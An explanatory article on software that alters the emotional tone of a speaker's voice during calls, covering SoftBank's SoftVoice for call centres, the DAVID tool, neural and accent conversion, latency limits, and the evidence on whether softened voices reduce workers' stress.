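# Real-time AI alteration of emotional tone between human speakers

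## Where the software sits in a conversation and what it changes

Tone alteration means using software to change the tone of a real person's message after they produce it and before someone else receives it. The software can alter a voice on a telephone call, a face or voice on a video call, or a written message.

When a customer rings a company about a bill and begins to shout, software on the line can analyse the pitch and intensity of the shouting and make the voice sound calmer as the customer speaks. The call-centre worker hears the same words with much of the harshness gone. SoftVoice, which the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank (2026) launched in February, works this way.

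In this call, the customer is the speaker, whose message the software alters, and the worker is the listener, who receives the altered version. (In text conversations, the equivalent terms are writer and reader.) The deployer is the company that runs the call centre, because it put the software into the conversation. The vendor is the company that makes and sells the software, here SoftBank. The user is the person the alteration serves. In this call that is the worker, even if the worker never asked for the software or adjusted its settings.

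### Tone and prosody

Tone is what speech or writing conveys about feeling and attitude beyond the literal content of the words. Bailenson, Beall and colleagues (2004), in *Transformed Social Interaction*, give the example "He's a winner", which can mean that or the opposite, depending on how someone says it. Speakers convey much of their tone through prosody, which is their pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality. Some specialists use "prosody" more narrowly. Rachman, Liuni and colleagues (2017), in *DAVID*, keep it for patterns that run across a whole phrase, such as a rise at the end of a sentence, and treat a voice's general pitch level and quality separately.

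Writing has no prosody, so its tone comes from word choice and punctuation. A program that softens an angry email therefore has to change the wording, while one that softens an angry voice can leave every word in place. Vendors of voice software emphasize this difference. A SoftBank official told the Yomiuri newspaper, in Asia News Network's *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026), that it is effective to remove "just the upsetting element" and leave the content of the conversation unchanged. The words do stay the same, but the customer's meaning may not, as the "winner" example shows. If a furious customer says "wonderful service" sarcastically, a filter that removes the fury may make the remark sound almost like a compliment.

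### Three positions

This kind of software can change how other people hear its user, how the user hears other people, or how the user hears their own voice. Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier (2021), in *The shallow of your smile*, call these production, perception and feedback. Speaking-side alteration serves the speaker by changing how others hear them, while listening-side alteration serves the listener by changing how they hear someone else.

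Speaking-side alteration covers the widest range of uses. Sanas sells software that changes call-centre workers' accents, and Alta Voce sells software that adds warmth or authority to a voice or face. Guerouaou and colleagues describe two further cases. In one, an online hiring service masks a candidate's sex, accent or ethnicity so that the recruiter cannot discriminate. In the other, a patient calls 911 through a filter that makes the voice more assertive, and the operator sends help that more urgent cases needed. An experiment supports the second case. Mock patients who phoned medical triage with a more dominant voice got more urgent responses from doctors, who attributed their decisions to the medical situation rather than the voice. The software does much the same thing in both cases, so whether a use is fair does not depend only on where the software sits in the conversation.

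The obvious listening-side use is in calls like the shouting customer's. *Supporting Interpersonal Emotion Regulation of Call Center Workers via Customer Voice Modulation* (Lee, Nam and Lee, 2024) treats the problem as emotional contagion, in which a customer's bad mood spreads to the worker who has to stay pleasant. SoftVoice changes the customer's voice on the listening side, but a company could also change the worker's voice on the speaking side. Guerouaou and colleagues mention transforming an operator's tired voice so that customers become less aggressive.

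The least familiar arrangement changes how people hear themselves. In *Regulating Feelings During Interpersonal Conflicts by Changing Voice Self-perception*, Costa, Jung and colleagues (2018) put dating couples in separate rooms and had them argue for ten minutes, over an audio-only Skype call, about something they really disagreed on. One partner in each couple heard their own voice through headphones while speaking, either unchanged or slightly lowered and calmer. The other partner heard the real voice throughout.

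Self-reported anxiety rose in every group except the people who heard themselves sounding calmer, where it fell slightly, by 0.41 on a five-point scale, relative to a neutral conversation beforehand. The researchers had not told anyone about the filter and nobody noticed it, though one participant thought the lower voice might be the start of an illness. The result is only suggestive. The analysis covered 24 couples, the other nine emotions on the questionnaire did not change, and the statistics did not show the interaction the theory requires between hearing one's own voice and having it calmed.

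In a second experiment by Costa and colleagues, 22 people debated politics while hearing their own voices with the pitch lowered by 5.5%. All of them noticed the change but still reported feeling stronger and more dominant than with their ordinary voices, so this kind of effect does not seem to depend on secrecy. It may depend on speakers taking the voice for their own. In *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*, Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021) found that such a change affects speakers only when they do.

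The table compares one example of each position. The emergency call example assumes that the patient turned on the filter and did not mention it.

| What changes | Example | Whose voice | Who chose the change | Who knows of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How others hear the user | A filter makes a 911 caller sound more assertive (imagined case from Guerouaou and colleagues) | The caller's | The caller | The caller only |
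| How the user hears others | SoftVoice softens a shouting customer | The customer's | The company running the call centre | The company; SoftBank's launch announcement does not mention telling callers |
| How the user hears their own voice | One partner in an arguing couple sounds calmer to themselves (Costa and colleagues) | That partner's, in their own headphones only | The researchers | The researchers only |

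Alteration is covert when at least one of the two people does not know about it. The emergency call is covert because the 911 operator does not know that someone else's voice has been altered. The couples' argument is also covert, but there the partner does not know that their own voice has been altered. A customer who had not been told about SoftVoice would be a third case, because the worker would hear an altered version of the voice the customer spoke in.

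Where the software sits in a conversation also somewhat affects how acceptable people find it. Guerouaou and colleagues asked 303 people, most of them young, western and educated, to rate short descriptions of possible uses. They were more accepting of changes to how others hear the user than of changes to what the user hears, whether that was another person's voice or the user's own.

### The wider field and its neighbours

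Communication researchers place software that alters a speaker's tone in a larger category. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Levy define AI-mediated communication as contact between people, through some medium, in which a computational agent acts "on behalf of a communicator" by changing, adding to or writing messages to serve a goal of the exchange or the relationship. The definition covers spelling correction and Gmail's ready-made replies as well as filters on a live voice. Hancock and colleagues classify these systems by how much the AI changes, in which medium, towards what goal, how independently of the sender it acts, and whether it works for the sender or the receiver.

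In these terms, SoftVoice makes a limited change to audio for the receiver, with calm as the goal and without the sender's supervision. Hancock and colleagues observed that most tools of their day worked for senders, but they expected receivers to make more use of them. SoftVoice supports that prediction because it softens callers' voices for the benefit of workers. Their phrase "on behalf of a communicator" fits it less well, because the company that buys the software is not one of the two people talking and has its own interests in how the call goes. The company has no obvious role in a definition that covers only a sender and a receiver.

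Tone alteration is a narrow part of this field, and several other technologies sit close to it.

Noise removal takes out sounds the speaker did not make, such as traffic or other conversations in the room. SoftBank includes it in SoftVoice as a separate feature. Translation puts the speaker's words into another language while keeping their meaning. Hancock and colleagues count it as AI-mediated communication, but translation should preserve the speaker's tone, whereas a tone filter is meant to change it.

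Emotion recognition estimates what a speaker feels and reports it, perhaps as a label on the worker's screen. Tone alteration may use such an estimate as its first step. SoftBank's press release of May 2024, which Verdict quoted, described a combination of "emotion recognition and voice processing technology". A worker who hears only the softened voice can't check the estimate against the customer's original voice, as they could if the software only displayed the label "angry".

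People most often confuse tone alteration with voice cloning, partly because both rely on voice conversion, software that changes chosen properties of a voice while keeping the words. According to *Clones, Filters, and Fakes... Ethics and AI*, from the French sound and music research institute IRCAM, a vocal filter leaves the speaker recognisable, while a vocal clone replaces the speaker's vocal identity with another person's. To recreate General de Gaulle's radio appeal of June 18, for example, the actor François Morel recorded the speech, and IRCAM's scientists converted his voice into de Gaulle's with a model trained on recordings from the 1940s. The clone kept Morel's delivery but changed his vocal identity, whereas a tone filter keeps the speaker's identity and changes the delivery.

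IRCAM uses the word "fake" only when someone intends to deceive by passing off the product of a filter or a clone as an ordinary recording. Guerouaou and colleagues call emotional voice filters "vocal deep-fakes" whether or not anybody hides them. IRCAM's usage is more helpful for live calls because it separates what the software does from what people let each other believe.

Finally, a chatbot replaces the speaker. Hancock and colleagues leave assistants such as Siri and Alexa out of their definition because these do not represent another individual. That boundary has become harder to draw since language models arrived. In *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication*, Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues (2025) built a prototype text chat in which two people never write to each other directly. Alice chats with an agent that stands in for Bob. The agent picks out a piece of information, such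 as Alice's trip to the cinema yesterday, and passes it to a second agent, which stands in for Alice in Bob's separate chat. The second agent mentions the trip when a suitable moment comes. For two people who quarrel over politics, Aoyama and colleagues suggest agents that drop the outbursts and pass on only the core arguments, in an understanding manner. This has the same purpose as a tone filter, but Bob never receives any version of a message Alice wrote, so the system is better described as a pair of substitutes that exchange information than as an alteration of her words.

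### From virtual reality to the call centre

The idea of software that adjusts how people appear to each other predates current AI. In 2004, Bailenson and colleagues described it for shared virtual spaces, where a computer tracks each person's gaze and gestures and uses them to draw a figure, or avatar, that the others see. Because the computer draws the scene separately for each viewer, it can show something different from what the person did. The researchers called doing this deliberately "transformed social interaction". On the speaking side, someone with a nervous tic could filter it out before transmission. On the listening side, someone who found a speaker's hand movements distracting could have their own computer leave them out. Bailenson and colleagues thought it inevitable that behaviour would be separated from its display, and worried that people who could not trust what they saw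 would have little reason to take part. They also ran a small test of whether people can tell the difference, in which 41 students had to decide which of two avatars another person was controlling, knowing that the other copied their own head movements after a delay. The students were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The test involved only head movements, so it is weak evidence about voices.

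Software for altering voices followed in the 2010s, when Rachman and colleagues released DAVID, a free program that makes a speaker sound happier, sadder or more afraid with a delay of less than 20 milliseconds. Its makers wanted the speaker's own voice as it would naturally sound in another mood, whereas earlier speech synthesis had often aimed at a convincing stranger or a cartoonish version of the speaker. They offered DAVID as a tool for psychology experiments, but commercial use soon followed. By 2021, Jean-Julien Aucouturier, who worked on DAVID and on the survey of acceptable uses, was also affiliated with Alta Voce, a connection to bear in mind when reading the survey's favourable results.

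SoftBank's product began in an in-house programme for new business ideas, and researchers at the University of Tokyo worked on it. In 2024 it was still a research project called "Emotion Canceling", with a launch planned by March 2026 (SoftBank, 2024). It launched on schedule. Bailenson and colleagues had mostly imagined participants setting their own filters, though they allowed that the system's operator might do it for them. In a call centre, the company operates the system and chooses the filters.

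## How a voice is altered while someone is speaking

Software that softens an angry voice can only change its sound, and four properties matter most. Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Each speaker has a usual pitch and a range around it. Intensity is the physical strength of the sound, which listeners hear as loudness, and it is measured in decibels (dB). Speech rate is how fast someone talks. Formants are the frequencies that the throat and mouth strengthen by resonating, and they shift when the mouth changes shape.

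### What anger, fear and a smile sound like

Anger has the clearest pattern. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech* (Schewski, Magimai Doss and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies, excluding any that used actors, and found that angry people speak at a higher pitch, louder and faster. Not every study shows all three changes. When researchers provoked drivers in a simulator, the drivers' voices had louder peaks, but the timing of their speech did not change.

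The differences are easier to compare in acted speech, because the words can stay the same. In *AlbEmo*, Loka, Lili and colleagues (2026) recorded ten Albanian speakers saying six neutral sentences in seven emotional styles. The table gives their averages for five of the styles.

| Style | Pitch | Intensity compared with neutral | Length of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 157 Hz | – | 3.54 s |
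| Anger | 197 Hz | +8.8 dB | 2.96 s |
| Fear | 214 Hz | +0.6 dB | 2.81 s |
| Happiness | 221 Hz | +5.9 dB | 2.91 s |
| Sadness | 154 Hz | −3.3 dB | 3.74 s |

Angry and happy speech have similar average pitch, volume and speed, all higher than in neutral speech, so software that responded only to these averages might soften a delighted customer's voice along with a furious one's. Human listeners evidently use other cues too, since they identified the intended emotion 73% of the time, compared with the 14% expected from guessing.

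Pitch conveys much of the emotion in a voice. *Cortical haemodynamic responses predict individual ability to recognise vocal emotions* reports an experiment that weakened one or two vocal cues at a time. Listeners still recognised angry speech when only its pitch was intact, and did worse when its pitch was flattened. Pitch is therefore an obvious feature to alter when trying to make a caller sound calmer.

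Fear is harder. The Albanian speakers acted it with a high, fast voice that was barely louder than usual, but Schewski and colleagues found no consistent pattern for fear or anxiety in people who really felt it. A filter trained on acted fear may therefore miss real fear. More generally, *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) describes the mapping between acoustics and emotional states as still "unclear" after nearly three decades of research.

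A smile is audible because it changes the shape and length of the vocal tract, which shifts the formants. *Good vibrations*, a review of research on positive emotions, found that happy voices had higher first and second formants, higher pitch, a wider pitch range and more intensity. Speech rate showed no clear pattern, as nine studies found happy speech slower and five found it faster. To add a smile, software can shift the formants without changing the pitch, a method that *Even violins can cry* describes for both speech and music. The effect is subtle, and in *Emotional contagion to vocal smile*, 25 listeners correctly identified artificially smiling and unsmiling voices 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

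### Changing a voice by fixed rules

The simplest software applies the same rule to all incoming speech. It shifts pitch by a ratio, because people hear pitch in ratios. Musicians measure these shifts in semitones, and twelve semitones make an octave, which is a doubling of frequency. Lowering a voice by 4 semitones therefore means multiplying its frequency by 2^(-4/12), which takes a 300 Hz voice down to about 238 Hz. Angry speech in the Albanian recordings is about 4 semitones higher than neutral speech, so this shift would bring the average angry voice there back to its neutral pitch.

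This rule lowers the whole voice but leaves its rises and falls as wide as before. A second rule narrows them, so the voice sounds flatter while its average pitch stays the same. Suppose a speaker averages 220 Hz and peaks at 330 Hz, 1.5 times the average. Halving the range on a logarithmic scale means taking the square root of that ratio, so the new peak is 220 × √1.5, or about 269 Hz. A dip to 165 Hz rises to about 191 Hz.

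DAVID, the free program from Rachman and colleagues, works by rules like the first. It has four effects:

- Pitch shift moves the whole voice up by half a semitone for "happy" or down by 0.7 of a semitone for "sad".
- Inflection bends the pitch at the start of each utterance. In the "happy" setting the pitch begins 2 semitones low, overshoots to 1.4 semitones high and settles within half a second.
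- Vibrato makes the pitch waver about 8.5 times a second, by up to 0.4 of a semitone each way, and gives the "afraid" voice its tremble.
- Filtering strengthens or weakens the highest frequencies, from about 8,000 Hz, so that the voice sounds brighter or darker. Standard telephone lines cut off well below that, so this effect would do little on an ordinary call.

"Happy" combines the upward shift, inflection and a brighter sound, "sad" combines the downward shift and a darker sound, and "afraid" combines vibrato with a different inflection.

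Rachman and colleagues tested these settings on about 85 listeners in France, Britain, Sweden and Japan. Each listener heard a neutral sentence, then the same recording either altered or unchanged, and chose between happy, sad, afraid, neutral and none of these. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The listeners recognised "sad" 39.4% of the time, "afraid" 38.4% and "happy" 33.3%. These rates are clearly above chance in all four languages, but well below the 69%, 62.4% and 54% that Rachman and colleagues quote from earlier research on human portrayals of the same emotions. Listeners often mistook the frightened voice for a sad one, perhaps because the tremble sounded like someone about to cry.

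The listeners also rated each voice's naturalness on a scale up to 100. In French, real emotional speech scored 64.9, the "sad" effect 52.2, "happy" 46.9 and "afraid" only 22.0. The listeners knew that some voices were artificial, which probably made them suspicious of every voice. People who are not warned notice much less. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people read a text aloud while DAVID gradually changed how their own voice sounded to them, and only 14% reported anything odd. That figure is more relevant to covert alteration than the naturalness ratings.

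DAVID cannot change how fast someone speaks. Speeding speech up would require words the speaker has not yet said, and slowing it down would put the output further and further behind the speaker. This is a serious limitation for a tool that works on emotion, because research cited in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) found speech rate critical to converting emotional style.

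Rachman and colleagues also designed DAVID to add emotion to a neutral voice and did not test it on voices that were already emotional. They warn that a sad voice made happier could keep its slow pace and falling melody and give the listener conflicting cues. Lowering the pitch of an angry caller's voice would probably cause a similar problem, because the delivery would still be rapid and clipped.

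### Separating a voice into parts and rebuilding it

Neural voice conversion breaks speech down into a description, changes part of that description and generates new sound from the result, rather than adjusting the incoming sound directly. *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges* (Sisman, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2020) calls these stages analysis, mapping and reconstruction. Older systems used hand-built models of the voice for analysis and reconstruction, whereas current ones learn most of the process from recordings.

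The usual aim is to hold three things apart: the content (which speech sounds occur, in what order), the speaker's identity and the prosody. Systems divide them differently. StyleStream 2.0, which Liu, Lee and Anumanchipalli (2026), in *StyleStream 2.0*, built to change a voice live, puts identity, accent and emotion together as "style". It works in four steps:

1. A network turns the incoming speech into 50 sets of numbers per second that describe its content. In training, the network had to predict the written text through a bottleneck of only 45 possible codes, which left little room for information about who was speaking or how.
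2. A second network condenses a sample of the desired voice into a single list of numbers, its style.
3. The system swaps in that list, or edits the original speaker's list to follow a written instruction, such as one asking for a different emotion.
4. A generator combines content and style into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and a final network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a waveform that people can hear.

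Tone alteration has to change a voice while keeping the speaker's identity fixed. *Voice Conversion for Likability Control via Automated Rating of Speech Synthesis Corpora* (Suda, Takamichi and Fukayama, 2025) describes a system that does this for how likable a voice sounds. The system takes the content, a description of the speaker and a target likability rating, and only the rating changes. Asking people to rate thousands of recordings would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a second model to predict listeners' ratings and used its predictions as training labels. The predictions correlated moderately with human ratings (0.46), so the voice converter learned from a rough approximation of what people like.

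Current systems that can copy an emotion from a recording may still be poor at producing one from a written instruction. When StyleStream 2.0 had a recording to imitate, people rated the emotional similarity of its live output at 4.27 out of 5. When it had to change a speaker's emotion from a written instruction, an automatic classifier detected the requested emotion in only about 14% of the results, compared with 47% for accents. The classifier's limitations may partly explain the low score, since no system scored above 37% for emotion in a related test of building voices from written descriptions. *Emotion-Aware Prefix* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 91.2%, up from 47.5% without its added control module, but the tests differ, so the numbers are not comparable.

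### What accent conversion has to change as well

A system that changes only emotion or identity can leave each vowel and consonant roughly as the speaker pronounced it. Accent conversion has to replace some of those sounds, so it must edit the part of the description of the speech that other voice converters try to preserve.

*PHONOS* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) adds a translation step to change a speaker's accent. The system turns speech into a sequence of codes for short units of sound, translates the codes typical of Indian English into those typical of General American, and rebuilds the voice from the new sequence. The researchers built it to protect privacy by hiding where a speaker comes from, but a call centre could use the same steps.

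Training such a system is difficult because speakers can't usually supply recordings of themselves with a different accent. Quamer and colleagues made artificial ones by having a text-to-speech program read each sentence in an American accent, stretching the result to match the original speaker's timing, and converting it into that speaker's voice. They then trained the translator to convert each real recording into its artificial version.

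An automatic classifier labelled 13.5% of the original recordings as native speech and 97% of the converted ones. Twenty human listeners heard a smaller change, and their average rating of how foreign the speech sounded fell from 5.00 to 4.14 on a nine-point scale. They rated even American speakers at 3.90, so the conversion had closed most of the gap. The test used only four Indian speakers. The system also keeps each speaker's original rhythm and pauses, which can carry traces of an accent.

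The conversion damaged some of the words. Speech-recognition software got 11% of words wrong in the original recordings and 24% after conversion. The encoder and decoder around the translator caused most of the damage. When Quamer and colleagues ran the recordings through those parts without any translation, the error rate was 35%, probably because the encoder had learned mainly from native English. Human listeners might do better or worse than the software. Still, a product meant to make workers easier to understand could instead make them harder to understand.

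### Keeping up with a live conversation

Because live software cannot wait for the end of a sentence, it cuts the incoming sound into short blocks, converts each one and joins the results. *Zero-VC* (2026) uses blocks of 20 milliseconds, while other systems use several hundred. Joining the blocks can leave audible breaks, so *X-VC* (2026) overlaps neighbouring blocks and fades from one into the next.

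Many systems also wait for a little of the speech that follows, because how people pronounce a sound depends partly on the sound after it. This look-ahead improves accuracy but adds delay. In *DarkStream* (2025), a system for disguising speakers, the total delay was 84 ms without look-ahead and 203 ms with 140 ms of look-ahead.

A system's delay is roughly the length of a block, plus the look-ahead, plus the computing time. For StyleStream 2.0, running on a consumer graphics card, this is 300 + 80 + 140.7 = 520.7 ms, about half the delay of its predecessor. Blocks of 160 ms would cut the delay to about 370 ms, but speech-recognition software would get 14% of words wrong instead of 12%. Blocks of 600 ms would lower errors to about 11% but push the delay past 800 ms. *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025)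 introduced the first accent converter able to work live, with a delay that Quamer and colleagues put at 0.8 seconds. PHONOS has a much shorter delay of 241 ms, made up of an 80 ms block, 120 ms of look-ahead and about 41 ms of computing.

Converting only the speaker's identity is faster. *SynthVC* (2025) achieved a delay of 77.1 ms on one core of a laptop processor, with 50 ms for the audio block and 27.1 ms for computing.

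Even if the delay for one block is low, the lag will grow if the computer processes speech more slowly than it arrives. *TVTSyn* (2026), the system that PHONOS extends, has a delay of about 79 ms on a graphics card and 132 ms on an ordinary processor, and the paper describes both as fast enough for live use. But on the ordinary processor, each second of speech took 1.2 seconds to process, so the software would fall 12 seconds behind during a minute of continuous speech. Larger blocks can solve this, as they did for PHONOS, which kept up on an ordinary processor with a delay of 370 ms.

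The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives guidance on the delay between when one person speaks and when the other hears it. According to its *One-way transmission time* (2003), which the ITU still lists as in force, most uses feel essentially immediate if the delay stays below 150 ms, although some highly interactive ones suffer even below 100 ms. The ITU advises network planners not to exceed 400 ms.

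The telephone call uses up part of the 150 ms before any alteration begins. As an illustration, take three of the ITU's planning values for an internet call:

- 25 ms to compress and decompress the speech with a common method
- 25 ms for a buffer that evens out irregular arrivals
- 10 ms to cross 2,000 km of optical fibre

These add up to 60 ms and leave 90 ms for the software. The next table adds the 60 ms to four systems' own delays.

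| System | What it changes | Its own delay | Delay with the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVID, from Rachman and colleagues | Pitch and brightness, by rule | 19.5 ms | about 80 ms |
| *SynthVC* | Speaker's identity | 77.1 ms | about 137 ms |
| PHONOS, from Quamer and colleagues | Accent | 241 ms | about 301 ms |
| StyleStream 2.0, from Liu and colleagues | Identity, accent and emotion | 520.7 ms | about 581 ms |

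Only the first two fit, and neither leaves room for a mobile connection, which adds another 80 to 110 ms by the ITU's figures. A delay of 301 ms would be usable but noticeable. The ITU considers about 225 ms satisfactory for most people on long international calls, but warns that callers expect no perceptible delay on local and regional ones. At 581 ms, people would probably begin to talk over each other. The delay affects both speakers even if the software alters only one voice. When the customer's words reach the worker 300 ms late, the customer also waits 300 ms longer for the reply, and may take the silence for hesitation or start speaking again.

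### Why tone and meaning do not separate cleanly

A tone filter can damage other kinds of meaning besides sarcasm. *Music Lessons for the Study of Affect* attributes prosody partly to meaning, as when pitch rises at the end of a question, and partly to emotion, as in the harsh timbre of a threat.

A customer who says "You charged me twice" is asking a question if the pitch climbs from 220 Hz to 330 Hz on the last word. The rule that halves the pitch range would stop the climb at 269 Hz, half as far in semitones, and the worker might hear an accusation instead. Emphasis also changes the meaning. Stress on "me" suggests that the company should have charged someone else, while stress on "twice" makes the number of payments the complaint. Speakers mark stress largely with extra pitch and loudness, which a filter for anger would reduce.

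A neural system trained to recognize questions might be able to preserve their final rise in pitch, but this is difficult to do live. A look-ahead of 120 ms is shorter than most words, so the software usually cannot detect that a sentence is about to end. Rachman and colleagues left sentence-final rises out of DAVID for this reason.

Training a network to learn content by predicting letters also does little to preserve tone, because a sincere "great" and a sarcastic one have the same letters. Some of the difference may survive anyway. The tests of StyleStream 2.0 and PHONOS measure word errors, naturalness, accent and similarity between voices, but they don't check whether a question still sounds like a question or a sarcastic remark still sounds sarcastic.

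### Typical failures

The most familiar failure is a voice that sounds mechanical. Sisman and colleagues trace the "robotic" and "buzzy" quality of older systems to their vocoders, which treated the voice as steady within each short stretch of sound. Those vocoders also did not account for how pitch and formants affect each other, so changing both at once made the results worse. Neural vocoders have largely overcome this, but processing speech in blocks can make the voice less smooth from one block to the next. Liu and colleagues addressed this by training their generator on its own imperfect output. Without that training, word errors in live use rose from 12% to 19.5%.

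The speaker may also stop sounding like the same person. PHONOS was meant to keep each speaker's own voice in these tests, but recordings with a changed accent scored only 0.72 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original, where identical voices score 1. The same recordings scored 0.86 when they passed through the system without a change of accent.

Producing the wrong emotion is harder to notice because the voice can sound perfectly human, as when listeners heard frightened voices from DAVID as sad. Suda and colleagues found another example when they asked 100 people to compare voices set to different levels of likability. For three of the four speakers, listeners generally preferred the higher settings. For the fourth, a man, they liked the voice less as the setting went up, possibly because the system had failed to preserve his identity and the result sounded unnatural.

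Strengthening an effect has mixed results. With DAVID, stronger settings made the sad and frightened voices more intense but less natural. They made the happy voice easier to recognise, but did not make it sound happier.

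## Softening angry callers to protect call-centre workers

When a customer shouts at a call-centre worker, the worker usually has to keep sounding friendly. This is a form of emotional labour, which is managing one's feelings and how one shows them as part of a paid job. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a book largely about flight attendants, whose airline expected them to smile sincerely even at rude passengers.

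Emotional contagion makes this work harder, because people automatically imitate another person's tone of voice or expression and begin to feel something similar. A worker on the phone to a furious customer may therefore have to suppress their own anger while sounding pleasant. Lee and colleagues cite research that links this gap between felt and displayed emotion to stress, and links heavy emotional labour to health problems such as heart disease. These are correlations, so they don't show how much of the illness the work causes. Lee and colleagues see two ways to help, which are demanding less cheerfulness from workers and stopping the anger from spreading. A voice filter attempts only the second, so workers are still expected to sound cheerful.

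Estimates of how many workers face abuse depend heavily on whom the survey covers. Japan's labour ministry surveyed 8,000 workers of all kinds in fiscal 2023, and 10.8% had experienced customer harassment in the previous three years, down from 15.0% in the survey three years earlier. The rate was about 16% in shops, hotels and restaurants, according to *Every Employer in Japan Must Now Protect Its Workers From Customer Harassment* (Semans, 2026). In a 2024 survey by the union federation UA Zensen, nearly 47% of service workers reported abuse within two years, according to Tokyo Weekender. None of these figures is specific to call centres.

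### SoftVoice

SoftBank runs its own call centres, so it already had a use for the technology before developing a product. In May 2024 it published rules for its staff on handling abusive customers and announced the voice project. Reuters' *SoftBank Corp aims to help call centre workers* (2024) reported a plan to test the software inside and outside the company over the following year.

By then, a team led by SoftBank employee Toshiyuki Nakatani had been working on it for three years. *SoftBank plans to cancel out angry customer voices using AI* (Edwards, 2024) describes how ten actors performed more than 100 phrases in various emotions, including yelling and accusation, producing over 10,000 training samples. By the launch in February 2026, the training material had grown to 60,000 hours of recordings, according to Asia News Network.

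The 2024 version lowered the pitch of high, resonant voices and raised that of deep male ones. Angry speech is on average higher than neutral speech, but listeners may find a deep voice threatening for other reasons. One call-centre worker whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had a traumatic experience connected with very low male voices and felt stressed from the start of any call with one. The system also left a little anger audible so that the worker could still tell that the customer was upset. SoftBank did not mention in its launch announcement whether the commercial version does the same.

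Besides softening voices and suppressing noise, SoftVoice records calls and can play an automated warning on the worker's behalf if a customer is abusive or stays on the line too long. The warnings have three levels of severity. SoftBank calls them automated, but a manager has to approve them first, according to *"Don't Kill the Bears!" "Don't Use AI!!"* (2026), from the advertising news site AdverTimes. The warnings are the only feature that gives the customer a reason to stop. The filter only makes the shouting less effective, and the customer may not know why.

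It is unclear how many call centres use SoftVoice. SoftBank named no customers in its launch announcement, and AdverTimes named none when it described the product at the end of September, the day before Japan's new law on customer harassment took effect.

### What the 30% figure measures

SoftBank's main evidence is that, in tests during development, SoftVoice reduced "a perceived anger evaluation index" by more than 30% compared with unprocessed audio. About 300 people took part, according to AdverTimes. The Yomiuri newspaper, in a report carried by Asia News Network, instead wrote that pilot trials "reduced employees' mental burdens by over 30%". Tokyo Weekender repeated the claim that the psychological burden on staff fell.

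Perceived anger could fall without reducing workers' mental burden, because a worker may hear a calmer voice and still be upset by the words, or by the fortieth complaint of the day. Anyone can rate how angry a caller sounds in a recording, but measuring burden would require asking workers how strained or exhausted they feel, or counting sick days and resignations. SoftBank reported the anger index as a measurement and wrote only that the results "suggest" the system can reduce stress. It may also have run a separate trial that measured burden and happened to give the same percentage, but its announcement contains no such result. More likely, somebody restated the inference as a finding before it reached the newspaper.

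The percentage is hard to interpret even as a measure of anger. Suppose listeners rate anger from 1 to 5 and the filter lowers the average from 4.0 to 2.8, a cut of 30%. Numbering the same five answers from 0 to 4 would make the averages 3.0 and 1.8, a cut of 40%. SoftBank's announcement does not give the scale or the starting value, describe the listeners, or cite a published study with these details.

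SoftBank also reported no measurable harm to call quality or to "operator handling times", the time workers take to deal with a call. Measuring handling time requires operators taking calls, so the company presumably tested the software with operators at some point. A questionnaire about stress in the same test would have tested the claim in the newspaper much more directly.

### The KAIST study

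Lee and colleagues, mostly at KAIST in South Korea, measured the caller's apparent emotion and the listener's stress separately, though on a very small scale. They first interviewed 12 call-centre workers, all women, with an average of six years in the job. Most saw a need for software that would control the volume automatically. One said that high-pitched voices hurt her ears and that sudden yells were a problem because she usually listened at full volume. A simple limit on loudness would deal with sudden yells without having to detect emotion.

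The researchers also asked how the workers would feel if customers sounded like robots. Several worried this would dehumanise the customer or hide what the customer meant. One pointed out that not every customer means to sound angry and that the worker's own replies can matter, so a filter that hid emotion might cause unnecessary conflict. Another thought a system that changed the voice should show the worker in some other way what was going on.

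In the experiment, an actor played a customer demanding a service that the company could not provide under the agreement he had accepted. He complained rudely in a neutral voice and then in an aggressive one. The researchers made three altered versions of each recording, one with the pitch lowered by 50 Hz, one with the pitch flattened to a monotone, and one with both changes. Thirteen people, eleven of them university students, listened to all eight recordings, including the two originals, and rated their stress from 1 to 5. None had worked in call-centre customer service.

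The table shows where stress was significantly lower than with the unaltered recording. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the alteration had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

| Alteration | Neutral voice | Aggressive voice |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch lowered by 50 Hz | No significant difference | No significant difference |
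| Rises and falls removed | Less stress (p = 0.02) | Less stress (p = 0.006) |
| Both | No significant difference | Less stress (p = 0.001) |

Lowering the pitch, the most obvious way to calm a voice, did not clearly help on its own, but making the voice monotone did. A fixed step of 50 Hz is a bigger change for low voices than for high ones. It lowers a 150 Hz voice by about 7 semitones but a 300 Hz voice by only about 3. With six comparisons, one could easily look significant by chance. A common correction divides the significance threshold by six, to about 0.008. The two results for the aggressive voice still meet this threshold, but the one for the neutral voice does not.

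The monotone voice sounds robotic, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it may have lowered stress by weakening the listeners' sense of dealing with a person. If so, the dehumanising effect that the workers feared also made the listeners feel better, and a more natural-sounding filter might protect them less.

The evidence on contagion is weaker than the evidence on stress. When the caller was aggressive, listeners rated their own arousal (the intensity of their emotion) lower than the caller's. Lee and colleagues interpret a wider gap as a sign that less emotion spread, and the gap was widest for the monotone recording. But the gap was also significant for the original recording, so the alteration cannot be its only cause. Combining both alterations changed listeners' impression of the caller's emotion the most, which the researchers recognise as a danger to communication.

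The listeners reported understanding the altered recordings about as well as the originals. But the study had 13 listeners, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and the result for the monotone version of the neutral voice was close to significant (p = 0.053).

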